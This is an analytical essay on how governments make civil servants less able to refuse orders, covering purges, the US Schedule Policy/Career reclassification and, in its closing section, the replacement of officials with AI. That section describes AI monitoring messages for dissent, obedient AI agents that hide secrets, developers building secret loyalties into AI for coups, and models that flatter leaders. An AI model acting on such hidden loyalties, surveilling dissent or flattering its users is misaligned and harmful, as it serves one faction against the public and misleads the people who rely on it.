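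In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists describes their work as a "toy model", useful for a rough idea but not for precise forecasts. The model is about treason, whereas a civil servant who refuses an order usually wants the government to obey the law. Part of its reasoning still applies to civil servants. A skilled lawyer can refuse more easily because they recognise an unlawful instruction, know which judge is likely to agree and can find another job. But many able people support a leader out of conviction, so the trade-off between loyalty and competence is only a tendency, and a popular leader with a large party will suffer less from it.

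The refusal formula can take competence into account. If a willing official fails at a step with probability q, an order of n steps succeeds, without replacements, with probability ((1 − p)(1 − q))^n. If the old officials made no mistakes, cutting the refusal probability p from 0.1 to 0.02 helps the leader only if q is below about 0.08, since 0.98 × (1 − q) must exceed 0.9. If the loyalists fail at one step in ten, a ten-step order's chance of success falls to about 0.28, below the 0.35 before the purge.

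That result makes competence look like a stronger check than it is. A leader can tell a loyalist to redo a botched step, but an official who refused on principle will probably refuse again. Loyalists' mistakes also affect everything the office does, including pensions, permits and road repairs, while refusals affect only the orders that officials object to.

### Populist mayors in Italy

The best measurements of this trade-off come from Italian municipalities. For *A Costly Commitment*, Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni collected data on more than 8,000 of them, covering 1998 to 2020. They expected populists to clash with experts because populists win votes with simple promises that are easy to check, such as stopping all immigration, and experts tend to point out why these promises will not work.

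Towns that elect populists differ from other towns in many ways, so the researchers focused on close elections, comparing towns where a populist barely won with towns where one barely lost. The two groups should be much alike, so a sudden difference between them can be attributed to who won. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The researchers classed a mayor as populist if a party on a standard academic list of populist parties, such as the League or the Five Star Movement, supported the mayor's candidacy.

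Electing a populist mayor raised the yearly turnover of senior managers (arrivals plus departures per manager) by 0.13, from an average of 0.23. The share of managers with a university degree fell by 13 percentage points, from an average of 44 percent. The share of public contracts that ran over budget rose by 5.3 points, from an average of 9 percent, and towns repaid their debts more slowly. Turnover did not rise similarly among ordinary employees, whom mayors cannot easily replace.

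Italian mayors can remove managers without a purge law. They can let a temporary contract lapse, or push out a permanent manager by taking away responsibilities. Bellodi and colleagues sorted departures by their official reason and found that forced departures rose after a populist victory while voluntary ones hardly changed. However, the largest increase was in the category "other reasons", which accounts for more than a third of all recorded departures, so some managers in that category may have left by choice.

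The study has other limitations. A degree is a crude measure of skill. Populist mayors were more often newcomers, who might replace managers or overspend out of inexperience, although the results held when the researchers compared only newcomers. The method also found a jump in about one in five tests at victory margins where there should have been none, more often than chance alone would produce.

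The study also does not show that losing educated managers caused the cost overruns. Only 15 percent of Italian municipalities have senior managers, and financial performance generally declined more in smaller towns, which have fewer staff to replace. Bellodi and colleagues attribute both the loss of managers and the overruns to mayors determined to keep their promises whatever the circumstances. Some skilled managers may also have stayed and hidden their expertise until the mayor left, which other theorists have called "feigning". The town would then lose their advice even though it still employed them.

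### Whether lost competence restrains a leader

Incompetent officials hinder a leader most when an order is hard to carry out. Writing a regulation that will survive in court takes good lawyers, and the first Trump administration failed to add a citizenship question to the census partly because officials had justified it poorly. Closing a newspaper or dismissing 10,000 people takes much less skill. Most of the ways leaders weaken their opponents also take relatively little skill, so loyalists can do a lot of damage to a democracy even if they run ordinary services badly.

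Errors can also give opponents grounds to sue. The dismissal letters of February 2025 blamed employees' performance, though agencies had not assessed it, and this helped the unions win in court. Haste caused practical problems too. The Energy Department dismissed staff from the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and within days was trying to bring most of them back. Even so, the administration reduced the workforce, and the judgment against it led only to corrected paperwork.

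The loss of skill should have hurt a leader most at PDVSA, because oil paid for Chávez's social programmes. The company lost many of its engineers and geologists, and outside estimates put Venezuelan production below its 2001 level in every later year. Underinvestment and the takeover of foreign companies' projects in 2007 also contributed to the decline. Yet Chávez won the recall vote and two more presidential elections, helped by a steep rise in the oil price, and stayed in office until he died in 2013. The loss fell on ordinary Venezuelans. Hsieh and colleagues separately estimated that pushing petition signers into worse jobs cost the country roughly 3 percent of national income, though this depends on an assumption about how workers and employers share the gains from a good match.

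When dismissals make the civil service less competent, voters could in principle restrain the leader by blaming the government for worse services, as they do in Heo and Wirsching's model of sabotage. But a leader can try to shift the blame to saboteurs or foreign enemies. On this evidence, a purge mostly harms the public, and it also does some harm to the leader when an order is technically hard to carry out, a court is independent or money runs short.

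Leaders can soften the trade-off between loyalty and expertise by keeping experts where they need them, such as the tax office, and putting supporters where the work is simple. AI systems that did skilled work and never refused orders might let them avoid the trade-off altogether. A government can also keep its experts but remove their protection from dismissal, as the United States has done by reclassifying career posts, so that they know they could be fired for refusing an order.

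## Schedule F and its successor in the United States

Schedule F was a job category that President Trump created in October 2020 for career officials whose work bears on policy. Officials in it would have lost their protection from dismissal, but President Joe Biden abolished the category before any agency had moved anyone into it. Trump revived it in 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career, and on June 3, 2026 he moved about 8,000 officials into it. They kept their jobs and pay, but they could now be dismissed much more easily for refusing an order.

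### The protections a career official normally has

A federal agency that wants to dismiss a career official normally chooses between two legal procedures. Both protect officials who have completed an initial period, usually one or two years. Chapter 75 of Title 5 of the US Code covers misconduct and most other reasons. The agency must show that the dismissal promotes "the efficiency of the service". It must also give at least 30 days' written notice with its reasons, allow at least seven days for a reply, and explain its decision in writing. Chapter 43 covers poor performance and requires the agency to give the official a chance to improve first.

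Officials can appeal either kind of dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a body outside the agency, where the agency must produce evidence for the reason it gave in its notice. Those who lose can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. A manager who wants to dismiss a lawyer for refusing an unlawful order therefore has to find another reason that the agency can support with evidence. Section 2302, which the Office of Special Counsel enforces, also protects career officials who are whistleblowers or who refuse to break the law.

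### What reclassification removes

Chapter 75 and section 2302 have always left out posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Earlier presidents used this exception for political appointees, such as the aides in Schedule C, but Trump's orders apply it to career officials. Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress, explains that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) also used its own powers to exclude these officials from chapter 43.

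An official in the new category can therefore lose the job without notice, a stated reason or an appeal to the board. The ban on retaliation remains only as an internal rule. OPM (2026) announced that employing agencies, not the Office of Special Counsel, would enforce it. An official who believes the agency fired him for reporting fraud has to complain to that agency. This may work when a middle manager is at fault, but probably not when the agency's head gave the order.

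Courts may not protect reclassified officials who lose their right to appeal a dismissal. In *United States v. Fausto* (1988), the Supreme Court held that employees excluded from the civil service statute's appeal system cannot use the statute to contest their dismissal in another court. Reclassified officials can still sue under laws against discrimination by race, sex or religion, but those laws do not cover political opinions. They could also claim that a dismissal violated the Constitution, but such cases are harder to win.

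Five days after Trump signed the June order, OPM director Scott Kupor gave agencies a list of model documents that included a sample termination notice, in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Kupor, 2026). The order, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, changed the severance rules so that an agency can withhold severance pay from a reclassified official if a written notice cites poor performance or misconduct as the reason for termination. An agency that would rather not give a reason can pay the severance instead.

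Unlike political appointees, officials in the new category must still be hired on merit, and they can receive bonuses for outstanding work from a separate pool that the order tells agencies to set aside. The managers who can dismiss these officials also decide who gets the bonuses, which gives them another way to influence the officials.

### From the 2020 order to the 2026 rule

Trump signed the first order on October 21, 2020, less than two weeks before he lost the presidential election. It told agencies to list the posts that fitted the exception. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees other agencies' spending and regulations for the president, acted fastest. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later found that the budget office had proposed moving about two-thirds of its staff into Schedule F. Biden revoked the order on January 22, 2021, two days after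 taking office.

In April 2024, Biden's OPM issued a rule to make it harder to revive Schedule F. Officials moved against their will would keep the protections they had earned and could appeal the move. The rule also defined the exception's wording to cover only political appointees.

The 2024 rule could not stop a later president from trying again, but it delayed full implementation of Trump's second attempt by about a year. On January 20, 2025, he reinstated his old order with amendments and a new name. OPM then had to propose repealing the 2024 rule, take public comments for 45 days and respond to them. It did not publish the final rule until February 2026.

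OPM received 40,500 comments, of which 94 percent opposed the proposal and 5 percent supported it, according to its final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026). The commenters were not a representative sample of the public, because people with strong feelings send most comments, and one commenter claimed to speak for 3,200 submissions. OPM went ahead with the proposal. The Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026) estimated that the administration could reclassify about 50,000 officials, or 2 percent of the federal workforce.

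The final rule gave the job of moving posts to the president instead of OPM, which may protect the moves from legal challenge. Courts can strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but they have held that the president is not an agency under that act. In 1988 a federal appeals court overturned an earlier reclassification of posts because OPM had not justified it properly. If the president signs the list, there may be no agency decision of that kind to challenge.

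### The 8,000 officials and their posts

The order of June 3, 2026 came with a 229-page appendix of positions, and agencies had a week to complete the transfers. The law professor Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies. The number of officials is higher because several people can hold the same position. Kupor told reporters that 97 percent of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale.

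Agencies moved very different shares of their staff. The Office of Management and Budget, which has 518 employees, listed 137 positions, so it appears to have moved at least a quarter of its staff. The Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000 employees, listed 81. The budget office is important despite its small size because many orders that affect several agencies pass through it.

Many titles in the appendix have little to do with making policy. Bednar found managers of procurement, human resources and budgets, as well as lawyers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed epidemiologists and physicians, and the appendix does not explain what policy they make. Controlling these managers may be more useful to a president than controlling the people who write policy papers, because managers hire staff, sign contracts and release money.

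Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior posts because they best fit the words of the exception, and that it would add others after winning in court. Some later events are consistent with this. In August, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the department was looking for more posts to convert. The search was at an early stage, but one employee said it was "moving relatively fast". The June order also lets agency heads propose further posts to OPM with a written explanation, but the president must approve them. The 50,000 estimate is still a forecast.

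Lawmakers have struggled to find out whom the order covers. In July, more than 50 Democratic members of Congress demanded details. Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, attributed the confusion to how little documentation the administration had made public.

### Schedule G

Trump also created a separate category, Schedule G, by executive order in July 2025. It is for political appointees who make or advocate policy, whereas the older Schedule C is for those with confidential or "policy-determining" duties. Like other political appointees, those in Schedule G have no right to appeal their dismissal.

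Schedule G lets the president bring in more supporters, while Schedule Policy/Career makes existing career staff easier to remove. Together, they could let an agency dismiss a career official and give much of the same work to an appointee. The February rule requires agencies to fill Schedule Policy/Career posts by merit, but it does not stop an agency from leaving such a post empty and creating a Schedule G post beside it.

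### The lawsuits over reclassification

Unions and advocacy groups have challenged Schedule Policy/Career in several lawsuits. The first dispute is over what Congress meant by the exception. In the Washington case, Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress wrote it for political appointees and never let the president apply it to career staff. OPM replies that its wording describes the kind of work a job involves, and that Congress kept the exception when it extended appeal rights to more employees in 1990.

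OPM has a reasonable argument, because the statute refers to the character of a post and not to how its holder got the job. But the administration's reading has few obvious limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration's guidance covered work that involves "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals, which could include a secretary who forwards a draft. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes, so judges must now settle such questions themselves. The Court did not say how far its ruling applies to a president's reading of a statute.

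The challengers also rely on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without due process. Courts have treated a protected government job as property, so the challengers argue that the president cannot remove the protection without notice and a hearing. In 1954 a federal appeals court required agencies to follow the dismissal procedures before moving an employee out of the protected service. OPM answers that Congress repealed the wording that decision relied on in 1978. Bednar takes the due process claim seriously but expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to it than the lower courts.

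Neither of the two main cases had produced a ruling on these questions by late October 2026. In Washington, the government asked Judge Paul Friedman in August to dismiss the suit for lack of jurisdiction, and the groups filed their reply on October 23, according to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. In Maryland, two earlier suits became one when unions joined Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government environmental staff. In March they asked the court for permission to file a new complaint, and it had not ruled by mid-October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*. The reclassification remains in force.

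Congress could settle the matter with a statute. The Saving the Civil Service Act would limit the executive's power to move posts between categories. To become law, it would need either the signature of the president whose order it targets or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. It will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before January 2027. The Congressional Research Service lists narrower options, such as defining the words of the exception or forbidding agencies to spend money on reclassification. A spending ban might have a better chance, because Congress could attach it to a budget that the president wants to sign.

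### Dismissals based on the Constitution alone

The administration has also dismissed career officials without using the new category. In its dismissal letters, it cites Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, and bypasses the civil service statute. Maurene Comey, a Manhattan prosecutor and the daughter of the former FBI director James Comey, received such a letter in July 2025. If Article II permits these dismissals, the president can dismiss any career official and hardly needs Schedule Policy/Career.

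Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the theory in October 2026. He wrote that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*. The ruling does not decide whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful, because that category relies on an exception within the statute.

Other courts are considering similar dismissals of immigration judges, who are Justice Department employees and decide deportation cases. Wagner (2026) reports in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* that the Federal Circuit agreed in June to hear one case with all its judges, a step it reserves for its most important cases. On December 4, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that another challenge could go ahead.

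A separate OPM rule lets the agency declare current employees "unsuitable", order their removal and hear their appeals in place of the board. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the largest federal employees' union, and three other unions sued over the rule in August 2026. The case is at an early stage.

### The loyalty question in job applications

Reclassification affects current officials, and the administration has also changed how it hires new ones. In May 2025, OPM introduced a hiring plan with four essay questions for jobs at grade GS-5 or above, which includes many entry-level posts for graduates. One question, which unions call the loyalty question, asked applicants how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities" and which of these they found significant.

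The plaintiffs argue that the question makes applicants express political support or risk rejection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. They rely on Supreme Court decisions from 1976 to 1990 that forbid the government to hire or dismiss most employees because of their politics. Those decisions make an exception for jobs that properly require political loyalty. The government might also try to apply that exception to officials in Schedule Policy/Career, though courts would look at what an official actually does.

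On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole found that the question about the president's policies probably violated the First Amendment and paused its use nationwide. According to AFGE, OPM replaced the question and told agencies a week later to ignore answers to the old one. But applicants for these jobs had seen the old question for 16 months. Some may have decided not to apply, and others may have written what they thought an appointee wanted to read. The question is a poor test of loyalty because an ambitious applicant can fake the answer, but it could still discourage the people most likely to refuse an order from applying.

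### The case for reclassification

The administration defends its case mainly on democratic grounds. OPM argues that Congress has delegated power through hundreds of thousands of statutory provisions, far more than a president or a few thousand appointees can supervise. Career officials, whom voters cannot remove, therefore make many decisions in the president's name. OPM concludes that a president must be able to remove officials who undermine the programme the president was elected on. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* describes Trump's cruder version of this argument, in which job protections let a "deep state" resist him.

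OPM also argues that strong tenure is fairly recent. The Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced hiring by examination, banned dismissals for refusing to do political work but otherwise left employees easy to dismiss. Its drafters thought politicians would have little reason to dismiss people if they could not give the jobs to their supporters. Congress required written reasons for dismissal in 1912, gave veterans a right of appeal in 1944 and extended full appeals to other employees only in the 1970s.

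The 1883 reform did not create tenure, but that history does not make the present arrangement safe. The reformers were mainly worried about patronage, and they relied on merit hiring to remove the motive for political dismissals. An official who refuses an unlawful order poses a different problem. The patronage motive is weaker if the jobs are still filled by merit, but a leader may want a post to be empty, or its holder to be afraid, without having a supporter in mind for it.

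The second argument is that poor performers are too hard to remove. The White House cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could do so for serious underperformance. These are opinions, and some supervisors may never have tried to remove anyone. But their pessimism has some basis, because the Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that dismissing a poor performer could take six months to a year, and sometimes longer.

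The order does not address poor performance well. It mostly covers officials at the top of the pay scale, many of them supervisors, so it makes those supervisors easier to dismiss but leaves most of their staff as protected as before. One of the White House's figures fits the order's coverage better, since two-thirds of senior executives said that their agencies rarely or never dismissed or reassigned underperforming managers. Congress could also help with poor performance by shortening the dismissal procedure for all employees while keeping their right to appeal.

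The third argument is that officials obstruct lawful policies. James Sherk, who helped design Schedule F in the first Trump White House, later collected examples for the America First Policy Institute in *Tales from the Swamp* (2022). His examples include the slow drafting at the Department of Labor and the silence of lawyers at the Environmental Protection Agency. He also reports that career lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division refused to work on a case accusing Yale University of discriminating against Asian American applicants.

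If Sherk's account is accurate, these officials put their own views above a lawful decision of an elected government, which is what critics of resistance object to. But their refusal did not stop the department from suing Yale in October 2020. A collection of incidents also cannot show how common they were, and Kucinskas found little deliberate obstruction in her interviews with officials from the same period.

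### The case against it

The unions accept that presidents need the civil service to carry out their policies, and argue that reclassification will make it worse at doing so. In the complaint that Democracy Forward (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed in Maryland, they say that appointees depend on career officials' expertise, and that without it work from Social Security to the national parks "would grind to a halt". That exaggerates the likely effect of reclassifying 8,000 posts, since most of their holders will stay. The unions could more easily defend the claim that able people with other options will be less willing to take senior jobs from which a manager can dismiss them without a reason.

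Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, has criticised the plan since the first order. His *Public Management for Populists* (2022) treats Schedule F as part of a populist approach to government, in which a leader regards career officials as opponents to be controlled. He has also argued that research links politicisation to worse performance.

David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) compared federal programmes under politically appointed and career bureau chiefs, using grades given by George W. Bush's own administration. Programmes under appointees received lower management grades. The appointees had more formal education and more varied experience, but career chiefs knew their bureaus better and stayed longer, and both advantages were associated with better grades.

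Lewis compared appointees with career managers, but Schedule Policy/Career keeps career managers in place. His results therefore apply directly only if agencies replace reclassified officials with loyalists, or dismiss these officials so often that they no longer stay long enough to know their bureaus. Presidents may also have sent appointees to the more troubled programmes, which would make the appointees look worse than they were.

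Like a purge, reclassification could also discourage officials from telling their superiors that a policy is failing or may be illegal. OPM would reply that most private-sector employees in the United States work on the same terms and still give their managers bad news. But a private manager who punishes honest advice usually loses money, whereas a leader who wants to do something unlawful may gain from hearing fewer objections.

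The change also outlasts the president who made it. A Democratic president could use Schedule Policy/Career to dismiss officials whom Trump's agencies had hired, and each party might then treat the posts as rewards for its supporters. Supporters of the schedule could fairly answer that this is what accountability to voters means. But these dismissals would still leave less experienced people in the posts and raise the stakes of elections, which Cornell and Lapuente saw as a danger to democracy.

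### Evidence on party loyalty, turnover and cost overruns

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), by Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, provides some of the best evidence for both sides. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data to identify which officials shared the president's party. Political appointees changed with each new president, as expected, but career officials did not join or leave in such cycles, so at any time many worked under a president of the other party.

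The researchers then compared how the same procurement officers, who manage government contracts, performed under presidents of different parties. This rules out the possibility that, say, Democratic officers handle harder contracts. When the officer and the president belonged to different parties, cost overruns were higher by about 8 percent of the average overrun. If contracts normally ran 10 percent over budget, those of a mismatched officer would run about 10.8 percent over.

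Supporters of reclassification can point out that politics seems to affect work that is supposed to be neutral. Bednar also found many reclassified posts in procurement, among other fields. The effect is small, though, and Spenkuch and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that procurement officers feel less motivated, not that they are sabotaging the president. Managers can dismiss unmotivated officers, but the threat of dismissal may not motivate them. All the career officers in the data had normal job protections, so the study cannot show whether weaker protections would have reduced or increased cost overruns.

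The stability of career staff is an argument against Schedule F. An administration inherits people who know how contracts work, including many who did not vote for it, and their politics reduce efficiency only slightly. If officials left with every president, their replacements would share the new president's views but lack their predecessors' experience. In the Italian towns that Bellodi and colleagues studied, the loss of senior managers was associated with more cost overruns.

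### What has happened to officials who refuse

Some of what critics feared has happened. About 8,000 career officials have lost their protections, and agencies have a model letter for dismissing them. Critics' other fears remain predictions, including that 50,000 officials will be moved and that the 19th-century "spoils system", in which election winners gave government jobs to their supporters, will return. No new president has taken office since the June order, so nobody can yet tell whether new presidents will replace the officials in these posts.

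It is unclear whether any agency has used the new category to dismiss someone for refusing an unlawful order. Such a dismissal would be hard to detect, because the agency need not give a reason and the official has no appeal that would reveal the facts. In October 2026, the groups suing in Washington asked the judge to let seven members affected by the change testify under pseudonyms. This suggests the members fear retaliation, but it does not show that anyone has suffered it.

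One career lawyer lost his job after refusing an instruction, despite having ordinary protections. In April 2025, Erez Reuveni of the Justice Department admitted in court that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. By Reuveni's account, his superiors then told him to sign an appeal brief that called Abrego Garcia a terrorist, and he refused because neither the evidence nor the law supported it. The department suspended him and dismissed him within days. Attorney General Pam Bondi had said that lawyers who failed to argue zealously for the government would face consequences. The instruction was at least doubtful, because lawyers may not knowingly mislead a court. Reuveni has given a statement supporting the Washington lawsuit.

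His case suggests that reclassification matters less than it might seem for getting a single order carried out, because an agency could already suspend a protected official or give the task to someone else, as the Treasury did with David Lebryk. But a reclassified official loses the chance of winning the job back, and so is less willing to refuse in the first place. In the Brazilian survey by Schuster and colleagues, though, fear of dismissal was linked to less sabotage but not clearly to less open objection.

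The first section's formula gives a rough idea of how much the number of posts matters. Suppose an order has ten steps, each handled by a different official with a 0.1 chance of refusing. Three of the officials are in Schedule Policy/Career, where the risk of dismissal lowers that chance to 0.05, and the leader can replace each of them once with someone whose chance of refusing is also 0.05. The order's chance of success rises from 0.35 to about 0.47, because the other seven officials can still block it. If all ten were in the category, the chance would be about 0.98. These numbers are invented, but they show why the difference between 8,000 and 50,000 posts could matter a great deal.

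The example may understate the effect of reclassifying the first 8,000 posts, because many of them are managerial. A manager who fears dismissal is more likely to go along with an undemocratic order, and the earlier experiment with American civil servants suggests that staff take fewer concerns to such a manager. Reclassifying a manager's post could therefore also make the protected staff under that manager less likely to raise concerns.

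## Replacing officials with AI

Reclassification makes it easier to dismiss an official who refuses an order, but someone still has to do that official's work. If an AI system did the work, no official would be there to refuse. Leaders could also keep their officials and use AI to search their messages for dissent or to check their decisions against a model of what the leader wants. By late 2026 the US government had tried crude versions of these methods. AI had replaced few officials and mostly helped them with their work, but staff cuts were leaving fewer people to check what it did.

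### Monitoring officials' messages

Turkey's government judged officials' loyalty partly by their bank accounts, and Venezuela's used their signatures on petitions. Officials' emails and chat messages are better evidence of what they think of their orders, but a government would once have needed thousands of people to read them all. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to process and produce language, can sort them cheaply.

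Rozenshtein cites the resignation offer that the Trump administration emailed to federal employees in January 2025. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team used Llama 2, a model anyone can download from Meta, to classify the replies. A later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, and the team used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same software could detect disloyalty or dissent. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 interview with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein was less certain about what the team had done. He was relying on press reports and did not know how far the work had got.

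Reuters reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Trump appointees had told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Musk's team was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team.

American law does little to prevent this. The government manages its email centrally, and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, allows most monitoring of government employees' work communications because employees have limited privacy in them. Meta also cannot withdraw a model that the government has already downloaded.

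Monitoring would probably suppress quiet resistance more than open objection. In the Brazilian survey by Schuster and colleagues, officials under close supervision were less willing to engage in sabotage, but supervision had no clear link to open objection. Monitoring would also make it harder for officials to organise. In January 2021, Justice Department leaders could threaten to resign together because they had first discussed it on a call. Officials who expect software to read their messages would have to plan joint action in person or on private phones, which is slower and excludes colleagues they do not know well.

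The software would also flag many innocent people. Suppose 1 percent of two million employees intend to obstruct the government, and the software catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 18,000 obstructers and 99,000 others. These numbers are invented, but mistakes on this scale are likely whenever the people a government is looking for are rare. A leader might not mind, since wrongful dismissals frighten the officials who remain.

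### Screening decisions against the leader's preferences

Rozenshtein's main thesis is that AI could tell officials across the whole government what the president would want them to do, whereas monitoring only finds those who object. Under the theory of the "unitary executive", the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Rozenshtein argues that the theory has always been unworkable because one person cannot supervise millions, which was the point of Truman's joke about Eisenhower. AI could remove that obstacle and create what Rozenshtein calls the "Unitary Artificial Executive".

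In rough outline, developers would train a model, which Rozenshtein nicknames "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving more weight to recent ones. Agencies would run their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model, which would rate how well each one fits the president's priorities. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of the results and use the corrections to adjust the model.

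A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and leaves the rest to subordinates. The model could supply a presidential "opinion" on a wetlands permit or a guideline for organic labels that the president has never heard of. In the interview, Rozenshtein described it as an oracle that officials must consult before putting a policy into effect.

Such a system would make it hard for officials to claim they misunderstood the president, and would expose drafts that quietly departed from policy. It would do less about shirking, because an employee can do the minimum without breaking any rule. The food stamp employee who did only what was "technically required" under Reagan could have written memos that passed every check.

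In 2025, Musk's team built a crude tool that used a language model to pick out contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, according to ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). The tool processed only the first part of each document, and it valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Its developer said he would never recommend that anyone just run the code and do what it suggested. Even so, a few people had used it to produce a list of contracts to consider canceling without relying on the specialists who managed them.

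Goldsmith doubts that a model could learn a president's preferences, because they may not be stable. In September 2025, US forces attacked a boat near Venezuela and then struck it a second time. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike, although Rozenshtein thinks Trump would have ordered it if he expected no bad publicity. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable, but replies that a model should be compared with the officials who decide now, who also guess wrong. On this view, a model would be least useful for prominent decisions, which the president's advisers already watch, and most useful for the many small ones they ignore.

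Goldsmith also worries about losing deliberation, in which officials bring up facts the president did not know. Rozenshtein said it is an open question whether government needs human deliberation. Goldsmith's argument is the stronger one if a model is trained only on the president's past statements, because the model would apply an old opinion to a situation that might have changed the president's mind. A leader could reduce the problem by training separate models on trusted lower-level experts, as Goldsmith suggested.

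Goldsmith's hardest question was why any of this is bad, given that voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine the same tool in the hands of a president they oppose, and that a balance among the president, Congress and the civil service may better express the popular will. This reply is only partly convincing, because presidents of either party are entitled to have their lawful policies carried out. Screening is as defensible as an official's duty to obey lawful orders, and both become dangerous when the leader wants to weaken courts or elections.

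DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, replies that a president would gain more power by having information sent up than by sending preferences down. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office connected to several AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Each agent would draw on different streams of government data, and the president would consult the model before deciding.

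Replacing officials with AI would undermine their main advantage over appointees, which is that they know more. With AI, the appointees at the EPA who learned of major cases from public court filings could have searched the agency's files for them. New managers in Brazil's environmental agencies could have asked it which steps the law actually required. But DiNapoli warns that AI models tend to flatter their users and could create an echo chamber around the president. A leader who relied on them might get advice as uncritical as that of frightened staff.

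### Doing the officials' work

People still do the work under monitoring and screening. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) consider AI agents that could do any computer-based task as well as a human expert, and so take over much of what civil servants do. The president would then command what they call a "swarm of loyal robotic bureaucrats".

Human officials may refuse an unlawful order because they could be prosecuted under a later president, because the law gives them some protection if they refuse, or because of their own political and moral commitments. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to think that AI agents would have similar incentives by default, and expect the government to build them to obey unless the law requires otherwise. How today's models respond to bad orders has to be tested separately.

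Replacing officials would also remove potential whistleblowers. Whistleblowers exposed the 1968 My Lai massacre of Vietnamese villagers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the government to design its AI agents to protect secrets, which could tempt officials to give them the most controversial tasks. Losing whistleblowers might matter more than losing officials who refuse orders. Danielle Sassoon and David Lebryk did not stop the orders they objected to, but what became public about their cases helped judges, unions and states to act.

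AI agents could also act before courts can stop them. A judge restricted access to the Treasury's payment systems eight days after Lebryk announced his retirement. An agent with authority over payments could stop thousands of them in minutes. The people affected would then have to seek compensation, which is difficult to get from the federal government. Courts already struggle to undo completed actions. In 2025, for example, Judge Alsup found the dismissals of probationary employees unlawful but did not reinstate the employees.

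O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that an AI agent could act online without revealing that it belonged to the government. If such an agent hacked a rival politician, the victim might not know whom to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose AI in government, though, and some of them think it should have a large role because it could fix many of the bureaucracy's current problems.

### Power grabs with fewer people

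Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) extend the argument from ministries to whole states in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who has seized power has needed many people, including soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and those people could refuse. AI systems able to replace them would remove this constraint. The danger could come from a leader who makes a government's or company's AI workforce loyal to one person, from developers who build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or from a small group with sole access to the most capable AI. The paper covers elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their power as well as armed coups.

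AI would have solved only some of the Kapp Putsch's problems. Kapp's daughter could not find a typist for the new regime's manifesto, which a language model could have written and formatted in a minute. But Kapp also needed money, and AI would not have given him access to the Reichsbank's accounts while officials loyal to the elected government controlled them. An elected leader usually already has lawful authority over such systems, and so would gain more from AI than a coup leader without that authority.

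Rozenshtein gives the example of the Pentagon's Maven system, which lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. A commander who wanted to misuse the system would have far fewer people to persuade, and fewer would know enough to object.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the same change could happen without anyone planning to seize power. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil income depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they can be less responsive. AI could likewise make citizens less necessary. It would also attract any government that wants more control, because AI systems that the government can control do not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge orders out of personal conviction.

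Davidson and colleagues worry mainly that a small group could take control of the state, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also think that leaders themselves could lose control as AI systems make decisions too complex for them to follow. A leader who automates the civil service to make it more obedient might end up with a government that nobody understands well enough to direct.

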